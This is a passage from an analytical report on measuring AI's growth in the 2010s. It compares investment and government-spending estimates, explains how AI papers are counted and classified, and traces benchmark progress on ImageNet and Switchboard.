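From 2015 to 2019, investment grew 3.8-fold in the 2021 edition and 4.1-fold in the 2026 edition, or about 40% and 42% a year. These rates are close because the 2026 edition's figures are about twice the 2021 edition's in both 2015 and 2019, so the agreement depends on the choice of years.

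The two editions differ greatly on the years in between. The 2021 edition shows corporate investment flat from 2017 to 2018 and then rising by 11% in 2019. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that the boom was ending. The 2026 edition shows increases of 48% and 30% for the same two years, so investment nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019.

The earlier series was flat because a fall in acquisitions offset a rise in private investment. In the 2021 edition, acquisitions came to $19.8 billion in 2017, almost half of that year's total. Private investment rose by $13.6 billion in 2018, and all other types of deal made up at most $7.5 billion of that year's total, so acquisitions must have fallen by more than $12 billion. In the 2026 edition, acquisitions fell by less than $3 billion in 2018, and private investment, public offerings and minority stakes together rose by enough to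 lift the total.

Private investment is a better guide to the short-term trend, although the sources still disagree about how fast it grew. Between 2017 and 2019, it rose by 68% according to the 2021 edition and by 126% according to the 2026 edition. CB Insights' figures for start-up funding rose by 58%, from $16.8 billion to $26.6 billion. All three sources show an increase in each of the two years. Funding for AI start-ups was clearly growing quickly at the end of the decade, but no single growth figure for 2019 is reliable, because the three estimates are 6%, 20% and 35%.

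### Spending inside large companies

None of these series includes what large companies spend on their own AI research, staff and computers. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2017 that large technology companies such as Google and Baidu had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. About 90% of that went to research and deployment, and the rest to acquisitions.

This was at least as much as the total corporate investment for 2016 in the AI Index's 2021 edition, and more than half the total in the 2026 edition. The estimate is rough because few companies report AI spending separately. An engineer who improves a search engine with machine learning may or may not count as an AI researcher, and a data center serves many purposes. But even the low end of McKinsey's range implies that investment totals leave out a large part of the money spent on AI in the mid-2010s.

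Investment statistics leave out some of the spending by laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and an acquisition like this is counted once, in the year of the deal. DeepMind spent about $442 million in 2017 alone, according to its accounts, but the series excludes this because it was spending within a corporate group. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations, which do not count as investment either. Its tax filing for that year shows $7.9 million spent on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 did meet the usual definition of a corporate deal. Part of the growth in measured investment can therefore come from laboratories changing how they raise money.

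The omission may also affect growth rates, though it is hard to tell in which direction because nobody has published an annual estimate of internal AI spending for the whole decade. The series understate how quickly the total rose if internal spending grew faster than outside investment, but overstate it if the large companies had started earlier and start-ups were catching up.

More recent figures suggest that the AI investment missing from venture-capital totals can be larger than the totals themselves. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union, meaning spending by companies and governments on lasting assets such as software and research, could have been as high as €294 billion in 2023. It describes this as about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital that year ($123.6 billion). That ratio seems to compare euros directly with dollars;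 at 2023 exchange rates it would be nearer 2.6. The estimate covers a single region but a much wider range of spending, so the two figures cannot simply be added together.

### Government money

Government spending is even harder to measure, because countries have no common standard for it. The 2019 edition of the AI Index added up US federal budgets for fiscal year 2020 to get $4.98 billion for AI research and development. Civilian agencies expected to spend $973 million, half of it through the National Science Foundation. The remaining $4 billion was an estimate for the Department of Defense. Analysts at Bloomberg Government had searched the department's budget request for more than a dozen AI-related keywords and found 346 matching items.

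Keyword searches have the same problem here as they do with companies. They can count budget items that mention AI but pay mostly for aircraft or radios, and miss items that pay for AI without using the word. The figure also shows what the government planned to spend, not what it spent.

Counts of contracts give much lower amounts. Bloomberg Government found $728 million of AI-related federal contracts in fiscal year 2018, up almost 70% in a year. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts American public investment through contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, or $1.7 billion a year on average. That average is about a third of the budget estimate for 2020. Budgets also pay for government laboratories and staff, which never appear in a contract, so the two methods should give different totals. For Europe, Stanford HAI reports about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same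 period, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom.

China's public spending is the largest uncertainty. Stanford HAI estimates that guidance funds invested $184 billion in AI from 2000 to 2023, a fifth of the $912 billion they invested across all industries. That averages less than $8 billion a year, but the funds probably invested much more towards the end of the period than at the beginning, so the total doesn't show how much the state contributed in 2019.

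Earlier estimates of the Chinese government's spending on AI were probably too high. A 2019 Georgetown report that Arnold co-wrote suggested, according to Tech Brew, that the government was investing tens of billions of dollars less than people had thought. Some of the confusion comes from announcements, because governments publicise large AI programmes but, as the AI Index noted, it is less clear how much of the money they actually invest. The guidance-fund estimate covers many more years and includes stakes in companies, so it does not necessarily conflict with Arnold's finding.

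Adding guidance funds to the AI Index's totals could count some money twice. Quid's appendices list governments among the investors whose deals it records, so some state investments may already be in the series. But Stanford HAI warns that the Quid figures do not account for government-backed funding in countries like China. It is safest to report the two amounts separately.

### How to compare two estimates

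Most disagreements shrink when the estimates measure the same thing. The highest and lowest estimates for 2019 differ by a factor of 3.9, but a few differences in what they measure explain most of that gap.

1. Match the types of deal. CB Insights counted funding of start-ups, so the right figure from the 2026 AI Index is private investment, $58.2 billion, and not the total of $103.3 billion. This reduces the gap to a factor of 2.2.
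2. Match the age of the data. CB Insights' figure dates from January 2020, before many late reports had arrived. The 2021 edition of the AI Index is closer in time and gives $38.7 billion, which leaves a factor of 1.5.
3. Check the period, the region and the dollar year. Here both figures cover the whole world for the calendar year 2019 and neither is adjusted for inflation, so nothing changes.
4. Look at the minimum size and the treatment of undisclosed values. A minimum of $400,000 is too low to explain a gap of $12 billion, but estimates for undisclosed deals could.
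5. Compare the largest deals. If one source includes a few big companies that the other does not regard as AI companies, these may account for most of what is left.
6. Calculate growth within each source, over the same years, and never from a figure in one edition to a figure in another. Going from the 2021 edition's $48.9 billion for 2019 to the 2026 edition's $221.9 billion for 2020 would give an increase of 354%, whereas the two editions themselves show 39% and 115%.

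## How fast did the number of AI papers grow?

The number of AI papers rose steeply during the 2010s by some measures and hardly at all by others. The 2021 AI Index alone contains growth rates ranging from 1% to 45% a year.

| Source | What it measures | Change | Growth factor | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | AI papers posted | 5,478 (2015) to 34,736 (2020) | 6.3 | 45% |
| Scopus | AI's share of peer-reviewed papers | 1.3% (2011) to 3.8% (2019) | 2.9 | 14% |
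| Microsoft Academic Graph | AI conference papers | 2010 to 2019 | 1.09 | 1% |

arXiv is an online archive, owned by Cornell University, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Its growth reflects how many AI papers people wrote and also how many of them they chose to post. The Scopus figure is a share, so it leaves out the growth that AI had in common with the rest of science, and the number of AI papers must have risen faster than 14% a year. The Microsoft figure covers only conference papers. In the same database, AI journal papers rose by 19.6% in 2019 and by 34.5% in 2020.

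Microsoft also defined AI narrowly, but that can't be the main reason the conference figure is so flat. It counted only papers with the subject tag "artificial intelligence", and just a quarter of the papers at the 2020 meeting of AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, qualified. The AI Index repeated the count with a broader OECD definition, which adds machine learning and its subtopics, and found very similar trends.

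A better explanation is that conference publishing was weak across all fields. According to Stanford HAI's 2022 report, AI's share of all conference papers in CSET's data rose by more than five percentage points between 2010 and 2021, even though the number of AI conference papers had been falling since 2019. CSET's data also show more growth than Microsoft's. Stanford HAI's 2023 report gives 75,592 AI conference papers for 2010 and implies about 107,000 for 2019, a rise of 41%.

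The conferences that researchers care about most can also grow rapidly while the total number of papers stays flat. Microsoft found that the top 20 AI conferences published only 13.7% of all AI conference papers but received 47% of the citations. If these 20 conferences doubled in size, the total number of conference papers would rise by only about 14%.

### Preprints

A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors make public before peer review. Posting preprints became a habit among AI researchers during the decade, and this inflates the arXiv figure:

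Growth on arXiv = growth in papers written × growth in the share that authors post

Scopus data give a rough measure of growth in the total number of AI papers. Between 2014 and 2019, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose about 3.5-fold in China, 2.75-fold in the United States and twofold in the European Union. If the world total rose about 2.7-fold in those five years, the share of papers on arXiv must have more than doubled to produce a 6.3-fold increase there. Some of the gap between arXiv's growth and the world total's may come from arXiv's mix of subjects. Machine learning and computer vision made up nearly two thirds of its AI papers in 2020, and machine learning grew faster than AI as a whole.

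The contrast is even larger over a longer period. Stanford HAI found that AI papers in preprint archives grew 30-fold between 2010 and 2021, while AI journal papers grew 2.5-fold. The preprint figure clearly overstates the growth in research output. The arXiv staff also suggested that researchers have more reason to post their papers when they see colleagues doing so.

The arXiv count also depends on which category authors choose for each paper. The AI Index added up seven categories: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, robotics, neural computing and two for machine learning. Only 1,923 of the 34,736 papers in 2020 had "artificial intelligence" as their main category, so a search of that category alone would have missed almost 95% of the papers.

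### How a paper comes to be counted as AI

Most counts follow roughly the same steps:

1. A database collects records of papers, including the title, abstract, date and authors' institutions.
2. The people making the count discard records outside its scope, such as papers in other languages.
3. They apply a rule or a program that labels each remaining paper as AI or not AI.
4. They merge duplicates, such as a preprint and the conference version of the same paper.
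5. They assign each paper to a year and to one or more countries.

The main difficulty in counting AI papers is deciding which ones to label as AI. The simplest method is a keyword list. CSET wrote one in 2019 and 2020 with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, and searched titles and abstracts for them. Some terms are specific to AI, such as "deep learning", but others, such as "image processing" and "pattern matching", also appear in work that few people would call AI. Lists also become outdated quickly. CSET's includes "support vector machine", a method popular before deep learning, but not "large language model".

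Elsevier combines keywords with a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples which papers to label as AI. The method begins with about 800 search terms that Elsevier has rated as core, medium or low, and gives each paper a weight:

Weight = 5 × core terms + 3 × medium terms + 1 × low terms

A paper with two core terms, one medium term and four low terms gets 10 + 3 + 4 = 17. Elsevier then divides by the length of the title and abstract, so that long abstracts do not score higher just for being long. The result is one of 15 features that the classifier uses. Others record whether Scopus files the paper under AI or computer science. Elsevier trained the classifier on about 1,500 papers and checked its results against papers that experts had classified by hand. The search terms alone had returned about seven million papers, so the classifier must reject many that merely mention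 AI.

The 2019 edition put growth in peer-reviewed AI papers at about 7% a year from 1998 to 2018. The 2021 edition put it at about 14% a year, with a nearly twelvefold rise between 2000 and 2019. Both figures come from Scopus, and the slightly different years cannot explain a gap that large. The gap seems to come from a change in Elsevier's method for the 2021 edition, which raised the accuracy of the data only from 80% to 84%.

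CSET's classifier identifies AI papers without using keywords. Its developers took SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, and trained it further on arXiv papers, using those in six AI-related categories as positive examples and all others as negative ones. The classifier then labeled papers that had never been on arXiv. Its definition of AI therefore depends on which papers arXiv's authors and volunteer editors put in those categories, and CSET can update it by retraining the model on newer papers. The classifier works only on English text.

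The AI Index uses the CSO Classifier to identify AI papers in OpenAlex. The program uses a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the links between them. It searches a paper's title and abstract for exact topic names, then for words with related meanings. It then removes topics that do not fit with the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to. A paper on machine translation might therefore count as AI even if its abstract never mentions AI.

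*AI articles, by selected country*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), uses another mixture of methods, starting with the subject class that Scopus gives each journal and supplementing it with an algorithm.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a labeling method works. Precision is the share of papers labeled as AI that really are about AI. Recall is the share of all AI papers that the method finds. Together they determine how far a count is from the truth:

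Reported count = true count × recall ÷ precision

Suppose a database holds 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are about AI. A strict keyword list contains only terms like "deep learning", while a loose one also includes terms like "image processing".

| | AI papers found | Other papers labeled AI | Reported count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict list | 600 | 50 | 650 | 92% | 60% |
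| Loose list | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% | 90% |

The loose list yields almost three times as many papers from the same database. It includes one and a half times as many AI papers, but most of the additional papers are on other subjects.

A loose list can also make growth look slower. Suppose that the number of AI papers quadruples to 4,000 over a decade while the other 9,000 papers stay the same. The strict list now reports 2,450 papers and the loose list 4,500. Measured growth is 3.8-fold with the strict list but only 2.5-fold with the loose one, because 900 irrelevant papers are in the count both times. (The opposite error is possible too. If researchers in other fields start to mention machine learning more often, a loose list counts more of their papers each year.)

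In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) tested four methods of identifying AI papers. They compared each method's labels with arXiv's own categories and checked how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method recognised. They also applied all four to CSET's collection of 72.6 million papers from 2010 onwards.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall at top conferences | AI papers in CSET's collection |
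|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 79% | 62% | 50% | 2.5 million |
| Microsoft's subject tags | 80% | 64% | 44% | 2.7 million |
| Clusters of papers that cite each other | 89% | 72% | 76% | 1.7 million |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | 89% | 87% | 81% | 2.7 million |

The keyword list missed half of the conference papers, even though CSET's analysts had put considerable effort into it. The trained classifier did best, but it had an advantage, since many of the conference papers were also on arXiv and therefore in its training data. Some of its apparent mistakes are also debatable. For example, it rejected a conference paper about the anonymous online marketplace Silk Road, which has little to do with AI.

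On arXiv, the classifier's errors nearly cancel out, so its count would be 98% of the true one (87% recall ÷ 89% precision), but this may not hold for other databases. About 16% of the papers in the test were about AI, and the classifier wrongly labeled about 2% of the rest as AI. In a database where only 4% of papers are about AI, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 64% and make the count about a third too high. The real error is probably smaller, because papers on history or surgery are easier to tell apart from AI papers than the mathematics and physics papers on arXiv are.

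Microsoft's tags and the trained classifier produced totals within 0.3% of each other, but only 56% of the papers were the same, so similar totals do not show that two methods agree. About five million papers counted as AI under at least one of the four methods, but only 595,000 did under all four. AI research is evidently so loosely defined that a large part of any count depends on the definition used.

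### How the totals changed between editions

From 2022 to 2024, the AI Index took its publication totals from CSET, then switched to OpenAlex. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the lowest count for 2010, and the 2023 edition gives the highest.

| Edition | First year | Last year | Growth factor | Annual rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162,444 (2010) | 334,497 (2021) | 2.1 | 6.8% | English |
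| 2023 | about 200,000 (2010) | 496,010 (2021) | 2.5 | 8.6% | English and Chinese |
| 2024 | about 88,000 (2010) | 242,290 (2022) | 2.8 | 8.8% | English and Chinese, new method and sources |
| 2026 | about 102,000 (2013) | about 258,000 (2024) | 2.5 | 8.8% | English, computer science only |

The 2026 edition reports growth of 6.3% in 2024, which implies an OpenAlex total of about 242,600 for 2023. The 2024 edition gives almost the same total for 2022, but it covers all fields in two languages, while the OpenAlex total covers only computer science in English.

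The largest break is between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The 2024 edition's total for 2022 was 1.1% higher than for 2021, so its figure for 2021 must be about 240,000. That is less than half of the 496,010 in the previous edition, although a footnote describes the new numbers as slightly different. CSET had changed its classification method and its sources. Language cannot be the reason, since both editions cover English and Chinese. The count of conference papers for 2021 fell by a larger proportion than the total, from 85,094 to 31,629.

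Despite this, the editions report fairly similar growth rates, all between 6.8% and 8.8% a year. The lowest comes from the 2022 edition, which described its 2021 data as probably incomplete.

Growth accelerated in the middle of the decade, which these averages don't show. In the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions, the number of AI journal papers grew little between 2010 and 2015. It then grew by about 16% a year according to the 2022 edition, 15% according to the 2023 edition and 13% according to the 2024 edition. The number of machine learning papers grew faster, roughly quadrupling between 2015 and 2021 in the 2023 edition's data and increasing nearly sevenfold between 2015 and 2022 in the 2024 edition's. *The state of global AI research*, by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, which is at least 15% a year.

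### Papers in Chinese

Most bibliographic databases contain mainly English-language papers, so they miss much of what Chinese researchers write. To correct this, CSET added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese database, to its collection. The classifier doesn't work on Chinese text, so CSET uses Chinese keywords to find the AI papers in CNKI.

The AI Index first included Chinese-language papers in its 2023 edition. Its count for 2010 rose by 23%, from 162,444 to about 200,000. The count for 2021 rose by 48%, but part of that increase came from records that had arrived late. The size of that part can be estimated from preprint archives, because nearly all the papers on arXiv are in English. The count of AI papers in these archives for 2021 rose by 15% from the previous edition. If late records added 15% to all English-language papers, the 2021 total would include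 about 385,000 papers in English and 111,000 in Chinese. Chinese-language papers would then make up 22% of the total in 2021, compared with 19% in 2010.

On this estimate, leaving out Chinese-language publications makes the field look a fifth smaller but lowers its annual growth only from 8.6% to 8.2%. The effect is much larger for some types of publication. The count of AI theses for 2021 rose from 1,140 in the 2022 edition to 29,880 in the 2023 edition, presumably because CNKI collects theses from Chinese universities.

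CSET's published data have since gone back to covering English only. In October 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the series as covering papers in English and Chinese. By April 2026, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) described it as covering only papers with an English title or abstract. According to the later page, coverage of Chinese research is limited because many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources.

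CSET counts a paper once for each country its authors work in, and Our World in Data adds up the countries to get its world totals. A paper by an American and a Chinese researcher therefore seems to count twice. This would exaggerate growth somewhat, because international collaboration was increasing. Papers with both American and Chinese authors rose about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, according to the 2023 edition, while all AI papers rose 2.5-fold.

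### Growth compared with all of science

Researchers in most fields published more in the 2010s, so some growth in AI papers was to be expected. Over the longer period from 2000 to 2019, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers in Scopus grew nearly twelvefold, and their share of all peer-reviewed papers rose 4.6-fold, from 0.82% to 3.8%. This implies that the total number of peer-reviewed papers grew about 2.6-fold, or 5% a year. AI papers grew by about 14% a year, nearly three times as fast.

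In the same data, AI's share of scientific papers rose 2.9-fold between 2011 and 2019. If the total number of scientific papers kept growing by 5% a year, it rose about 1.5-fold in those eight years, and the number of AI papers rose 4.3-fold, or about 20% a year. This is probably the best single estimate of growth in peer-reviewed AI research during the decade, though it depends on Elsevier's classifier and the assumed 5% growth in all papers.

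The shift is smaller in CSET's data. According to the 2022 edition, AI's share of all journal papers rose about 1.7-fold, from 1.5% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2021. Elsevier's figures for individual countries imply about 125,000 peer-reviewed AI papers worldwide in 2019, and so about 29,000 in 2011. CSET's count for 2010 was already more than five times that 2011 estimate. It includes preprints, books and theses, but probably also many papers on the edges of AI. Such papers would raise the starting count and slow the measured growth, as the loose keyword list does.

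Computer science is a stricter comparison, because the number of computer science papers was growing too. Stanford HAI reports that by 2024, AI made up 40.9% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex, so some of the growth in computer science papers was itself growth in AI papers.

### China and the United States

By the end of the decade, China published more AI papers than the United States in most databases, from about 1.5 to 4 times as many depending on the database. The United States was ahead on arXiv.

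| Papers counted | Year | China's share | US share | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus, peer-reviewed | 2019 | 22.4% | 14.6% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft Academic Graph, journals | 2020 | 18.0% | 12.3% | 1.5 |
| CSET, journals, English | 2021 | 31.0% | 13.7% | 2.3 |
| CSET, journals, English and Chinese | 2021 | 39.8% | 10.0% | 4.0 |
| arXiv | 2020 | 15.7% | 32.5% | 0.5 |
| OpenAlex, computer science | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |

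Language explains much of the range. The labeling method also matters. In tests by Schoeberl and colleagues, China's share of AI papers varied from 35% to 44% depending on the method, while the American share stayed at 13% or 14%. Some databases are also missing authors' countries. OpenAlex lists no country for 39% of AI papers from 2024, which lowers every country's share.

The databases also count international joint papers differently. Elsevier uses whole counting, in which a paper counts fully for every country involved. Microsoft used fractional counting, which splits a paper equally among the countries, so if it has two American authors, one Chinese and one British, each country gets a third. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, and its national shares can add up to more than 100%.

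There is less disagreement about the direction in which shares of AI papers changed. In Scopus, China overtook the European Union in 2017 to become the largest source of AI papers. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used fractional counting on OpenAlex data and found that the shares of the United States and the European Union fell notably.

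American researchers were much stronger at leading conferences than in journals, which are less selective. Of the papers at the 13 top conferences since 2010, 45% had an author at an American institution and 25% had an author at a Chinese one.

### Companies

Universities wrote most AI papers throughout the decade. According to the AI Index, which used Elsevier data, companies contributed to 19.2% of American peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019. The same data imply shares of about 6% in China and 8% in the European Union. CSET put the share for American companies at 9.8% in 2021, but the two American figures are not directly comparable, because Elsevier counts a joint paper by a university and a company under both, while CSET's categories add up to 100%.

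Companies had a much larger presence at the main conferences. In work cited by the AI Index, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed measured the share of papers with an author from a technology firm in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue. In 2019 it was 29.0% at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, and 30.8% at KDD, a data mining conference. The share had risen since 2000 at all ten conferences they examined. They attributed the increase to a "compute divide" between large firms and most universities, which can't afford the same computers.

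Paper counts understate what companies contributed. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable machine learning models, chosen for reasons such as record scores or many citations. Companies have produced more of these models than universities since 2014, as Stanford HAI noted in its 2024 AI Index, but they accounted for about 8% of AI papers in 2022. A company that spends a year building one large model may publish a single paper about it, or none.

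### Conference attendance

Conference attendance is a useful check on paper counts because it does not depend on databases or classifiers. Perrault and colleagues reported that NeurIPS expected 13,500 people in 2019, over 800% more than in 2012. Attendance therefore grew at least ninefold in seven years, or about 37% a year. That rate is closer to the growth of AI papers on arXiv than to the 20% a year in Scopus, as expected, since NeurIPS and arXiv both attract mainly people who work on machine learning. This supports the view that machine learning grew much faster than AI research in general. But conferences also attract students, recruiters and investors, so attendance can rise faster than the number of researchers.

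Conference attendance stops being a useful check in 2020, when the pandemic moved most conferences online. Figures for 2020 and 2021 are a poor guide to how interest in AI had changed since 2019. Total attendance at nine large conferences almost doubled in 2020. IROS, a robotics conference, recorded 25,719 people that year because it left its talks online for up to three months, and about 2,600 in 2021. ICML, a machine learning conference, reported 29,540 for 2021, but this was the number of visitors to its sessions.

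### What a count says about effort and quality

A rising paper count is fairly good evidence that more people were working on AI, since no plausible change in publishing habits could explain a fourfold rise in peer-reviewed papers within eight years. The count is weaker evidence of how much more work they did, because researchers can divide the same results among more papers, and scientists in other fields can turn existing work into AI papers by adopting a machine learning method or just its vocabulary.

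Paper counts don't measure quality, so analysts often look at citations too, which change the international comparison considerably. By Microsoft's count, American researchers wrote 19.4% of AI conference papers in 2020 but received 40.1% of the citations, while Chinese researchers wrote 15.2% and received 11.8%. ETO also found that China led in total AI papers but the United States led in highly cited ones.

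Citations have their own faults. They take years to accumulate, and they measure attention, which popular datasets, software and literature surveys also attract. The average paper receives more citations when the field is growing, because there are more new papers to cite it.

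## How far did benchmark scores rise?

On most of the decade's well-known benchmarks, the best AI systems started far below the human baseline and ended at or above it.

| Task | Benchmark and measure | Early score | Late score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | ImageNet, top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 2.25% (2017) | 5.1% |
| Transcribing phone calls | Switchboard, word error rate | about 14% (early 2010s) | 5.1% (2017) | 5.1% to 5.9% |
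| Translating news | WMT English–German, BLEU | 20.7 (2014) | 35.0 (2018) | none |
| Answering questions about a text | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 67.8 (2016) | 95.4 (2020) | 91.2 |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 66.3 (2018) | 93.0 (2020) | 89.5 |
| Nine language tasks | GLUE, average score | 68.9 (2018) | 89.7 (2019) | 87.1 |
| Eight harder language tasks | SuperGLUE, average score | 71.5 (2019) | 90.3 (2021) | 89.8 |

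Lower scores are better in the first two rows, and higher scores are better in the rest. Speech recognition improved first, from about 2011. Vision scores jumped in 2012, machine translation improved in 2016 and 2017, and most of the gains in reading and general language understanding came from 2018 onwards. None of these tests distinguishes between today's leading systems.

### Image recognition

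The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. For each test photograph, a system chose five labels from a list of 1,000 categories, which included "cowboy boot" and more than 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph had one correct label, and an entry's score was its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. With five guesses, a system could also name other objects in the picture without penalty. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and the organizers tested them on 100,000 others.

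*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) describes the winning entries up to 2014. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu et al., 2017) gives the winning scores for all eight years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features and a support vector machine |
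| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | More detailed features of the same kind, compressed |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | A deep neural network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several deep networks, averaged |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | A much deeper network, with shortcuts between layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, a Chinese police research institute | 2.99% | Several networks combined |
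| 2017 | Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.25% | A network that learns which of its features to emphasise |

The largest fall, 9.4 percentage points, came in 2012 and was entirely due to AlexNet. The next best team that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Earlier entrants wrote programs to extract features such as edges and textures, and trained only the last step, which turned those features into a label. AlexNet learned its features directly from pixel colours. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, ran on graphics processors, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. Most teams had adopted deep networks by 2013.

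The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so the scores from the first three years are not strictly comparable. Russakovsky and colleagues thought the results were close enough to compare, because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed the same. The data did not change after 2012.

In the first year, most entries did far worse than the winner. The eleven teams' error rates ranged from 28.2% to 78.7%, with a median of 58.3%. By 2015, the leaders were almost level. ImageNet's official results for that year show a second entry 0.014 percentage points behind Microsoft's, or 14 photographs in 100,000. In 2016, according to ImageNet, the best three teams were within about 50 photographs of each other.

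The human baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labeled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same 1,500 wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list, so the test partly measured how well people had learned the list.

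A system seems to have first beaten this baseline in February 2015, though sources disagree. That month, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% with a Microsoft network that preceded ResNet. The paper called this the first published result better than the human one, but added that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, the winner of the 2015 contest. The timeline of milestones by Perrault and colleagues gives 2016, when the error fell below 3%.

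The contest also had harder tasks. In localization, a system had to name the main object and draw a box around it that overlapped sufficiently with the correct one. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 6.2% in 2017. In detection, a system had to find every object from 200 categories. Mean average precision, which rewards a system for finding the objects and penalises false alarms, rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 73.2% in 2017.

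The detection score nearly doubled in the first year, to 43.9%, but the organisers also supplied more training data. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of extra data. One team's 2013 method improved from 22.6% to 26.3% when retrained on the 2014 data, and the team's new method reached 32.0% on the same data. For this team, the better method therefore contributed more than the extra data. Comparisons for other teams also suggested that extra data added only one to four points.

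After the contest ended, researchers kept reporting ImageNet results, mostly as top-1 accuracy. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) shows top-1 accuracy rising from about 60% in December 2012 to 90.2% in January 2021, when a team at Google Brain set the record. Top-5 accuracy reached almost 99% in 2020. The later records are not quite comparable with the earlier ones because their developers first trained the systems on additional pictures, including some from Instagram. These scores also come from ImageNet's validation photographs, whose labels researchers could see, not the contest's test set.

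### Speech recognition

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic. A system has to write down what they say, and the score is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

The usual test set dates from 2000 and contains about two hours of speech, or 21,400 words. Researchers often also report results on a second set of the same size, CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk more casually.

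Deep learning reached speech recognition before it reached ImageNet. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used a deep network to identify the sounds of speech, where the older method had modelled each sound with a mixture of bell curves. This cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, though on a different set of calls from the later figures, so the results do not belong in the same series. Seide's 2013 talk, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total reduction on Switchboard at over 40% and called it arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the field's history.

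On the standard test set for conversational speech recognition, the error rate fell from about 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, and then 5.8% in October 2016. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported the last figure in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Their system combined several kinds of neural network, some for recognising sounds and others for estimating which words were likely to follow each other. They claimed to have matched professional transcribers, whose error rate was 5.9%.

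Until then, researchers had usually put the human error rate at 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. They measured their own baseline by adding the test calls to the weekly batch of recordings that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it, both without special instructions, so the baseline reflects ordinary professional work rather than the best that people can do.

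IBM reported a lower human error rate five months later in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a fourth checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
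| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

By IBM's baseline, neither system matched people on Switchboard, and both did much worse than people on CallHome. The systems also had an advantage on Switchboard, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appeared in the training data. In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1%, the same as IBM's best transcriber. It is fair to say that machines matched careful professionals on Switchboard in 2017, but not that they did so on casual conversation.

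Meanwhile, researchers were moving to LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings introduced in 2015. The word error rate on it fell to about 2% by 2020, according to Stanford HAI. The gap in error rate between clear and poorer recordings shrank from more than seven percentage points in late 2015 to less than one in 2020, so the systems had become much better at transcribing difficult audio.

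### Machine translation

The standard test for translation came from WMT, an annual conference that publishes news articles together with professional translations. Researchers most often used the English–German set from 2014, which has about 3,000 sentences. The score is BLEU, which measures how far a machine's translation overlaps with the professional one:

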